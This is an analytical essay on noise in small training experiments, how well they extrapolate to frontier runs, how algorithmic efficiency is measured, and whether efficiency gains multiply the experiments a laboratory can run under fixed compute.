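Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing both the starting parameters and the data order each time. The losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The standard deviation was still above 0.007 when they changed only the starting parameters or only the order. Comparing two methods with the same starting parameters, or with the same data order, therefore probably removes little of the noise.

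Suppose two methods truly differ by Δ in loss, and the standard deviation between seeds is σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many runs of each method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. The 1.96 is the cut-off for 5% significance, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance. The table uses σ = 0.008 and assumes each run takes 1% of the final run's compute.

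| True difference in loss | Runs per method | Total runs | Compute, relative to the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.016 | 4 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.008 | 16 | 32 | 32% |
| 0.004 | 63 | 126 | 126% |

The top row shows the gap between AdamW and Muon in Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues' experiment. One run of each would be enough if the researchers already knew σ from other runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, and confirming a difference of 0.004 would take more compute than the final run. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, an improvement that small saves only about 3% of the final run's compute, so the test would use more compute than it saved unless the laboratory used the improvement in many runs. Repeating a much smaller experiment would take less compute. If each run used 0.01% of the final run's compute, all 126 together would use 1.3%.

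The table is only a guide, because σ varies with the model and data, and five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Using few repeats also makes the result less certain than the formula suggests. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) trains each method with three seeds, so its 95% intervals extend 4.30/√3, or about 2.5, standard deviations either side of the average. With a measured standard deviation of 0.008, the interval is the average ± 0.02.

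Many pretraining studies use a single seed. *SPICE* (2026) does so to leave more compute for tuning, and cites standard deviations of up to 0.011 for models with 134 million parameters. This can be sensible, because poor hyperparameters often raise the loss more than an unlucky seed does. Wen and colleagues lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 by tuning, which is more than four times Kim and colleagues' σ.

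Reinforcement learning experiments can need far more repeats. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, confirming a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs per method, and confirming a 2-point improvement takes about 99. Repeats make a researcher more confident about which method is better on the small model, but they can't show whether the same method is better on larger models.

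### Performance on tasks

Loss is a convenient stand-in for ability, and a good one for some comparisons. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or architecture. This does not hold when the models are trained on different data, so a comparison of datasets has to use test scores or something close to them.

A small run's prediction may also fail after further training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once models have trained on enough data, those pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. This reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. A small experiment that measures only pretraining loss would miss it.

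Test scores are hard to extrapolate because small models often get almost everything wrong. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest model, at 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve to the scores of models with at most 10^20 FLOP. The curve's forecast for the largest model was 13 percentage points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

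One remedy is to measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which can rise steadily while the score stays near chance. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could pick the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large model's compute. Converting the probability back into a score is harder. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, it gets the question right when the three wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not when one of them has 40%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict.

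Van Adrichem and colleagues instead made the problems easier by degrees, so that even small models could solve some. In one version, a stronger model read the worked solution and helped choose each token, and a hint level set how much influence the stronger model had. Accuracy rose smoothly with both compute and hint level. The group fitted one formula for accuracy as a function of both, then set the hint level to zero to predict accuracy without hints. When they fitted it only to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, the forecast for the largest model came within 3 points of its actual score.

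Noise also affected these forecasts. The group used three models with different seeds at each compute budget below the largest. The average error across nine forecasts made from different sets of models was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 points with one seed per budget.

The stronger model was Llama 3.1 8B, which took about seven times as much compute to train as the largest Delphi model. A laboratory forecasting its own frontier run may not have a stronger model to use. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested other model families, they used the largest model available for the fit as the stronger model, and the forecasts were poor. For those families, simpler hints that show part of the solution to the model gave better forecasts, which in most cases were also more accurate than the standard curve's.

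### How far the evidence reaches

All of these tests with published compute used far less compute than frontier training runs. The table compares the largest run in several of them with Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Test | Largest run (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute, relative to that run |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets, Magnusson and colleagues | 6 × 10^20 | 800,000 times |
| Optimisers, Wen and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^21 | 360,000 times |
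| Muon variant, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* | 7.6 × 10^21 | 66,000 times |
| Muon with 72 billion parameters, Khona and colleagues | 4.8 × 10^22 | 10,000 times |
| Loss forecast, Marin | 10^23 | 5,000 times |

The size of the jump from experiment to final run also matters. An experiment with 1% of the final run's compute has to predict a run 100 times as large, which is a smaller jump than in Marin's forecast. With 0.01% of the compute, it has to predict a run 10,000 times as large. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered jumps of up to that size, but it predicted the loss of one recipe rather than comparing two recipes. The 150-million-parameter models in DataDecide predicted a run only 44 times as large.

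A forecast of the loss also applies only to the training recipe used in the small runs. If a developer changes the data mixture or starts repeating text in the large run, the old curve may no longer hold. Comparisons of methods can also mislead, because the method that does better in small runs can do worse beyond the largest size tested. Some past innovations have helped mainly at large scale, so a laboratory that screens ideas with small runs may discard useful ones. This is one reason some researchers consider near-frontier experiments indispensable.

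## Measuring algorithmic efficiency and how it changes with scale

Researchers usually measure the benefit of a better method by the compute it saves. If reaching some level of performance took C₀ operations with the methods of a reference date and takes C operations now, algorithmic efficiency is the ratio:

A = C₀ / C

Effective compute, A × C, is the compute that the old methods would have needed to match a run of size C using the new ones. If A is 10, a run of 10^25 FLOP should do as well as a run of 10^26 FLOP using the old methods. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute with a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

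### How a saving enters 6ND

For a language model, a better method lowers the value of 6ND needed for a given loss by reducing the number of tokens or active parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needed about 1.1 times as many tokens as the best alternative, so A is about 1.1 for that change. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model that matched a dense one trained on the same trillion tokens, with about a seventh of the active parameters, so A is about 7.

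A better split between parameters (N) and tokens (D) can save compute even though it increases one of them. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would match Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The smaller model needs three times the tokens but a sixth of the parameters, so it takes half the compute.

Utilisation doesn't appear in 6ND. A laboratory that raises its MFU from 35% to 40% pays an eighth less for the same run but performs the same number of operations, so A stays the same. Savings measured in dollars mix changes in utilisation with changes in A. Hernandez and Brown cite DAWNBench, a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. They had found only a tenfold fall in operations for the same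 accuracy. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, fuller use of them and cheaper cloud computing.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, as their reference. They trained later models until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. To do so, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images processed.

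By 2019, reaching this accuracy took 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. The saving came partly from needing fewer epochs and partly from needing fewer operations per image:

| Model | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per image | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

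GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it reached the target in an eleventh of the epochs.

The value of A is sensitive to the choice of target. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30 instead of 44. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. With the usual schedule, many of the later models reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Lowering the rate smoothly often increased the measured efficiency two to four times, with little effect on the models' final accuracy.

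### Language models

Retraining a decade of language models to a common target would take a lot of compute, so most estimates rely on published results. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to such results and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

Later estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to a review by Epoch AI. One method is to pick a level of performance and track the smallest training run that reaches it. Each trend line then rests on a handful of models, and some lines imply implausible gains, such as 30,000-fold a year. The alternative is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date. This approach usually wrongly assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given time. The economist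 Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make one such estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

Simple comparisons still point to rapid progress. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, which suggests a two- to fivefold efficiency gain a year. The review's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is a personal judgement, and it is least reliable for post-training because companies publish too little about the compute they use there.

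A tenfold annual gain would imply that DeepSeek-V3 used compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and the visible differences in design seem too small to explain a millionfold gain. Better training data could explain part of it.

### How much is better data

Ho and colleagues' estimate, like most others, combines improvements in models with improvements in training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tries to separate the two. Patel and Han collected one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from a collection of web pages linked on Reddit to Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful text. Losses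 on different training data are hard to compare fairly, so they compared the models' scores on ten relatively easy tests.

At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the required compute by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The gain from recipes alone was only 24% a year. If the required compute had halved every eight months, it would have fallen about 500-fold over the same six years.

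Data quality may matter less for larger models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a large one can absorb both. Aggressive filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it for dozens of epochs. Much work on model design has aimed to make very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP does not measure this benefit.

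When a model is trained by distillation or on synthetic data, its measured efficiency depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model for about 3% of BERT's training compute. A appears to be more than 30 if only DistilBERT's own run is counted, but DistilBERT learned from BERT, and the two runs together took slightly more compute than BERT alone. Efficiency gains from distillation are large only if the teacher already exists or is used to train many students.

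### When A depends on compute

The definition of A implicitly assumes that a method saves the same factor in every run. This is true only if the loss falls equally steeply with compute under the old and new methods. Suppose the loss above its floor is a × C^(−p) with the old methods and b × C^(−q) with the new ones. An old-style run needs A × C operations to match a new run of size C, so:

a × (A × C)^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

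Solving for A gives:

A = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the exponent of C is zero and A is constant. The two curves are then parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. If the new curve is steeper, A grows with C, and the change is a scale-dependent improvement.

Correcting Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens is an example. The table starts from GPT-3 and applies Kaplan's rule, in which the number of parameters grows as C^0.73, to larger and smaller amounts of training compute C. It shows how much less compute the best split would need for the same loss, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula.

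| Compute with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | A from using the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^21 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 0.2 | 4.9 |

The correction saves no compute in the smallest run, which is already close to the best split, but it saves almost 80% in a run 10,000 times as large.

In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models also rises with the compute budget. Other gains may shrink with scale, as Wen and colleagues found for the newer optimisers.

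### The origins of past gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which innovations produced the large gains in language models since 2012. The innovations they first tested, in small ablation experiments, explained less than a tenfold gain. They then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type of model that transformers replaced, over a range of compute budgets.

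The transformer's loss fell more steeply than the LSTM's. According to the Epoch AI review, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These two points imply that A grows roughly as C^0.42. Extending the study's curve to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which over about twelve years is 2.23-fold a year. The gain at 10^15 FLOP over the same period is only 16% a year.

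Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the total efficiency gain at the 2023 compute frontier to the move from LSTMs to transformers and the later correction of Kaplan's split of compute between parameters and tokens. Most of the other innovations reduced the compute needed by a small factor that hardly changed with scale.

Growth in compute can then be mistaken for a series of new inventions. If A grows as C^0.42, the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier compute would almost double A each year even if nobody discovered anything. This part of the growth in A would stop if training runs stopped growing. An experiment with 1% of the frontier run's compute would also benefit less from the better methods, because its A would be about a seventh of the frontier's.

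The figure for 10^23 FLOP is uncertain because it extends the LSTM curve by a factor of more than a million. No run in the study exceeded 10^18 FLOP, and no LSTM run exceeded 10^17. A would probably change much less with scale if the reference were a well-balanced transformer from a few years ago, because later innovations barely altered the slope. The study also leaves out gains from better data and post-training, which may explain why its estimate of the annual gain is far below Epoch AI's best guess.

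### Whether large gains need large experiments

If the biggest gains appear only at scale, a laboratory may need large runs to find them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago examined whether this is so by reviewing the literature and running small experiments. They call an advance compute-independent if it already helps small models, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until the model is large.

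The team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings (a way to represent each token's position) and FlashAttention, all compute-independent, together gave a gain of about 3.5. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention with less memory traffic, so whatever it added to the 3.5 was a gain in speed, not a reduction in 6ND. The team classed the transformer as compute-dependent and cites gains of 10 to 50 for it at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains.

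The experiments don't establish this, because the team tested only one model size and relied on the literature to decide which advances depend on scale. The 3.5 figure does agree well with Patel and Han's 3.7 and with Gundlach and colleagues' limit of ten. All three results suggest that recent model design brings modest gains in small runs, but none measures the gain at frontier scale.

The classification also combines two properties that do not always occur together, since a method can save more compute in large runs and still show its value in small ones. Researchers first found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10^19 FLOP. At 35% MFU, a single H800 could complete such a run in eight hours, for about $16. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already ahead at 10^15 FLOP, and comparing two small budgets was enough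 to show that its lead was growing. Porian and colleagues likewise recovered the Chinchilla split with models of at most 901 million parameters, after tuning them properly.

Multi-query attention is a harder case because a small run would show little benefit. It reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, without saving any training compute. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and its importance became clear only as models grew. But researchers can calculate a model's memory use without training it, so they could have predicted the benefit if they had known that memory would become a constraint.

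Tom Davidson raised a related objection, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson agrees that this is a fair point, but replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 35% MFU, a hundred of these GPUs complete about 3 × 10^21 operations in a day, roughly 300 times the 10^19 or so used in the early runs. Experiments of this size may be large enough to reveal most scale-dependent gains. In that case, companies with a lot of compute would have an advantage even without running experiments near the frontier. There is least evidence about methods that do worse in every small run and better only at large scale, because a laboratory that tested such a method and gave up would have left little published record of it.

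### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders can't calculate A for most frontier models because companies don't disclose their training compute. In November 2026, though, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open problems in mathematics.

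A lower loss on the same test means more effective compute. How much more depends on the floor that the loss would reach with unlimited resources, which OpenAI doesn't know. The table shows the increase in effective compute that the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would imply for different floors, if the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−0.178), as in the refitted Chinchilla formula.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute |
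|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 4.9 times |
| 0.5 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times |

OpenAI's code may also have a different exponent, which adds to the uncertainty. Even a precise value would give only the product of A and C. With a floor of 0.5, the 13-fold growth could come from five times the compute and an A of 2.6, or from the same compute and an A of 13.

A flat loss doesn't show that A didn't improve, either. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, barely below GPT-4's, but a company can use better methods to train a smaller model to the same loss, which makes the model cheaper to serve.

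### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record a few days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Effective compute must have accelerated even more, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor. With a floor of 0.5 and the same exponent as above, effective compute would have grown roughly 1.4-fold a year before the break and 18-fold a year after it.

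Part of the change probably came from physical compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. One reason was that OpenAI had too few GPUs to keep scaling up at the earlier pace. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in larger runs. On this account, A and C both grew steadily, but the gains reached released models all at once.

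OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Neither account separates A from C. The slope after the break is also estimated from less than a year of data, too little to show whether the pace will last.

Measurement problems could also distort the record. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. A token that covers more text is harder to predict, so the two models' losses per token may not be comparable. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

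Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, tokenized the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. If both companies disclosed their pretraining compute, the ratio would show whose methods were more efficient, at least for predicting code.

### What the loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. He is the company's chief science officer and led the 2020 study of scaling laws. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

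| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Measuring A by the capability index would therefore show a lot of progress from GPT-4o to o3, where pretraining loss would show almost none, but C would have to include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

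Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP performs at least as well as Grok 4, and Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, then A is at least about 5 relative to the methods used for Grok 4.

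METR spent eleven weeks on a separate study of Anthropic, drawing on confidential research, staff interviews and results from unreleased models. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a German-language news report, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on benchmarks since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The likely cause is therefore better methods and data, including those used in post-training. METR estimated that AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, but called the figure uncertain.

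## The argument that better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Many experiments are partial training runs, so a method that lowers the compute needed for training should also lower the compute needed for an experiment. If so, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each time its algorithms improve. However, it is hard to decide what counts as the same experiment before and after the improvement.

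### From efficiency to the number of experiments

Suppose an experiment takes a fraction f of the compute for a full training run that reaches some fixed level of capability. With the methods of a reference date, the full run takes 6ND operations, where N and D are the parameters and tokens those methods require. Better methods divide this by A, so a research budget of K operations pays for:

number of experiments = K × A / (f × 6ND)

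N and D stay at their old values because A already includes any reduction in them. If a new method needs half the tokens, a researcher can halve D or set A to 2, but doing both would count the saving twice.

The formula also holds only if an experiment keeps needing the same number of runs. OpenAI noted in 2020 that some improvements make models easier to tune, while automated architecture searches add runs that aren't counted in the final model's training compute. EfficientNet, the most efficient model in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, owed much of its performance to such a search. If a method halves the compute per run but needs twice as many tuning runs, a fixed compute budget still allows the same number of experiments.

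OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* makes the basic argument that efficiency gains let researchers do "more experiments of interest in a given amount of time and money". In one of its examples, English-to-French translation, the transformer beat the score of a model from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. A group with enough compute for one experiment at that level could then run about 60.

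In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the idea to fixed hardware, a case OpenAI hadn't discussed. They considered the objection that past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing compute, and replied that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a GPT-3-sized system could be trained on a laptop, they wrote, every researcher with a laptop could run a GPT-3-sized experiment.

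That would require an efficiency gain, A, of about 50,000. A laptop that sustained 10^13 FLOP/s for a week would complete about 6 × 10^18 operations, while training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23. The example works only if "GPT-3-sized" means as capable as GPT-3, because a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 350 gigabytes for its weights alone, at two bytes each.

Nine days later, Davidson made the argument more forcefully in his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion assume that compute, an essential input, stays fixed while the supply of AI researchers grows. Davidson replied that the essential input is the number of experiments, which grows with A even if the chips stay the same. His later simulation with Houlden doesn't depend on this reply, because it holds compute for experiments constant and lets only cognitive labour grow as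 software improves.

### Three meanings of "the same experiment"

Suppose a laboratory has a research budget of 10^26 FLOP a year and a frontier run of 10^25 FLOP. Each experiment uses 1% of the frontier run's compute, or 10^23 FLOP, so the laboratory can run 1,000 a year. Now suppose its algorithms become twice as efficient.

If each experiment still uses 10^23 FLOP, the laboratory can still run 1,000, and each one trains a model as good as one that used to take 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

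If each experiment instead trains a model to the same capability as before, it takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP and the laboratory can run 2,000 experiments. This is the case in Davidson's argument.

The laboratory may also want each experiment to use 1% of the compute of its current frontier run. If it keeps using 10^25 FLOP for that run and gets a more capable model, each experiment still takes 10^23 FLOP and the number of experiments stays at 1,000.

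Fixing the operations and fixing the share give the same number here only because the frontier run hasn't changed size. The table adds one case in which the laboratory doubles the frontier run and another in which it halves the run, which leaves the frontier model as capable as before.

| What stays the same in each experiment | Before | A doubles, frontier run unchanged | A doubles, frontier run doubles | A doubles, frontier run halves |
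|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Capability of the trained model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the frontier run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

The row that applies depends on what the researchers want to know. Reinforcement learning fits the second row fairly well, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its attempts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, and treats this as a sign that compute limits research. But the method probably requires a capable model rather than a particular amount of training compute, and better pretraining reduces the compute needed to produce a capable model.

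Other questions depend on the number of GPUs in the run. A laboratory that wants to know whether its software will keep tens of thousands of GPUs working together has to test it on many GPUs, however good its algorithms are.

Comparisons between training methods are harder to assign to a row. Researchers can make them with small models, but they want to know which method will work better for the next frontier model. If finding out requires experiments of a certain size relative to the frontier run, the third row applies.

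### Why efficiency can cancel out

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this objection as a formula. They define E, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, as:

E = x × research compute / training compute

The ratio is the number of full-size frontier runs that the research compute is enough for. The factor x is the gain from extrapolating. If researchers can learn what they need only from full-size runs, x is 1. If they can extrapolate accurately from runs with a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000. In the example above, the ratio is 10 and x is 100, which gives 1,000 experiments.

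A cancels out of the formula because doubling it doubles the effective compute of both the research budget and the frontier run. The laboratory learns from better models, but the frontier model also improves enough that each experiment is no closer to it than before.

A cancels however training compute is defined, but the value of E depends heavily on the definition. Whitfill and Wu use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. With x at 100, that gives 33 experiments. Denain and Wu's estimates for the same year gave about 940, because they counted only the final runs of released models as training and treated everything else as potentially available for experiments. The true number is probably in between, since some of the money went to data generation and unreleased models.

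### Freezing the frontier

Davidson has replied that a laboratory can use its efficiency gains to train models of the same capability with less and less compute, instead of training a more capable frontier model. The compute used by the frontier run then shrinks in inverse proportion to A, and the number of experiments that use 1% of that compute grows in proportion to A, as in the table's last column.

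A laboratory can also split the gain between shorter training runs and a more capable model. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency, with which a developer could make training runs three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. On the same chips, the shorter run takes a third of the compute, so the laboratory in the example could run 3,000 near-frontier experiments instead of 1,000. Each would also finish sooner on a given number of chips, which helps when one experiment depends on the result of another.

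Something like a partial freeze in training compute has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its spending on R&D compute rose. Epoch AI also observes that models became more capable over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Progress can therefore continue for a while without larger frontier runs, although reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell how much total training compute changed.

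However, holding the frontier model's capability fixed only postpones the problem if the laboratory eventually wants a more capable model. Suppose A rises tenfold while the frontier run shrinks from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. Experiments at 1% of the frontier now take 10^22 FLOP, and the budget covers 10,000 of them. When the laboratory goes back to a run of 10^25 FLOP, those experiments are 0.1% of its size, so their results have to hold over a thousandfold increase in compute instead of a hundredfold one.

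The laboratory could check its most promising methods in 100 larger tests of 10^23 FLOP, which would take a tenth of its yearly budget. Freezing the frontier is therefore useful if small runs can narrow down the candidates. If they can't, most of the 10,000 experiments will help little with the larger model.

### Whether near-frontier experiments have become scarcer

Davidson also argues in his note that frontier runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If those experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but he says it did not.

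A reader commenting on the note objected that an individual company may not have faced such a shortage. If OpenAI spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million, it can still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments, each using 0.1% of the total. The reader conceded that the number of such experiments across all companies may have fallen, and that companies share less information than they used to.

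Davidson's estimate in that discussion was more modest than the claim in his note. He guessed that the number per laboratory had become "a bit smaller" over the decade, or had perhaps stayed level. He also thought that OpenAI's largest runs had once taken far less than 10% of its compute but no longer did. Spending estimates for 2024 fit his view of the recent runs, since GPT-4.5 cost about 8% as much as all of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. Comparable figures for the company's early years aren't available.

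More recent growth rates don't show a large fall in E either. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown by the equivalent of about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If OpenAI's physical compute had grown only as fast as its spending, E would have fallen by about a quarter each year. But a dollar buys more computation each year, so physical compute grew faster, and E may hardly have changed.

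Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. With x constant, that assumption fixes E.

Even a large fall in E wouldn't prove that near-frontier experiments are unimportant, because other things changed at the same time. Davidson guesses that human research effort grew perhaps a hundredfold over the decade, which could have made up for fewer experiments. Larger training runs also increased the efficiency gains from scale-dependent methods such as the transformer, so measured efficiency could keep rising even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas. The historical argument is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the hardware stopped growing.

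### How far researchers can extrapolate

Davidson's other reply is that researchers may be able to learn from runs that use smaller and smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute, which would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If the laboratory in the example learned to rely on experiments that use 0.1% of the frontier run's compute instead of 1%, x would rise from 100 to 1,000, and the number of experiments from 1,000 to 10,000. But doubling A adds no experiments if each experiment's share of the frontier run is fixed.

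Whitfill and Wu point out that if x is constant, its value doesn't affect whether software progress can keep accelerating. If hardware and the size of a frontier run are fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments can keep growing only if x keeps growing.

The tests of small runs described earlier suggest that x varies greatly between questions. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 as a reason to think that AI researchers could often skip large experiments, but predicting how one recipe will perform is easier than finding a better recipe.

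People who train frontier models have been less optimistic. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory has to use compute on a larger test before it can reject each of these, so running many small experiments is worth much less if they produce many false leads.

AI researchers might raise x by designing better experiments. Eth and Davidson expect them to find bugs before a run starts, concentrate on the most promising ideas and stop each run as soon as its result is clear. In an early example, described above, forecasts by GPT-5.6 Sol cut the training budget for choosing between pretraining runs by 34% to 43%. Savings of that size would let a laboratory run 1.5 to 1.8 times as many experiments. These savings are limited, though, because a laboratory can't eliminate the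 same waste twice.

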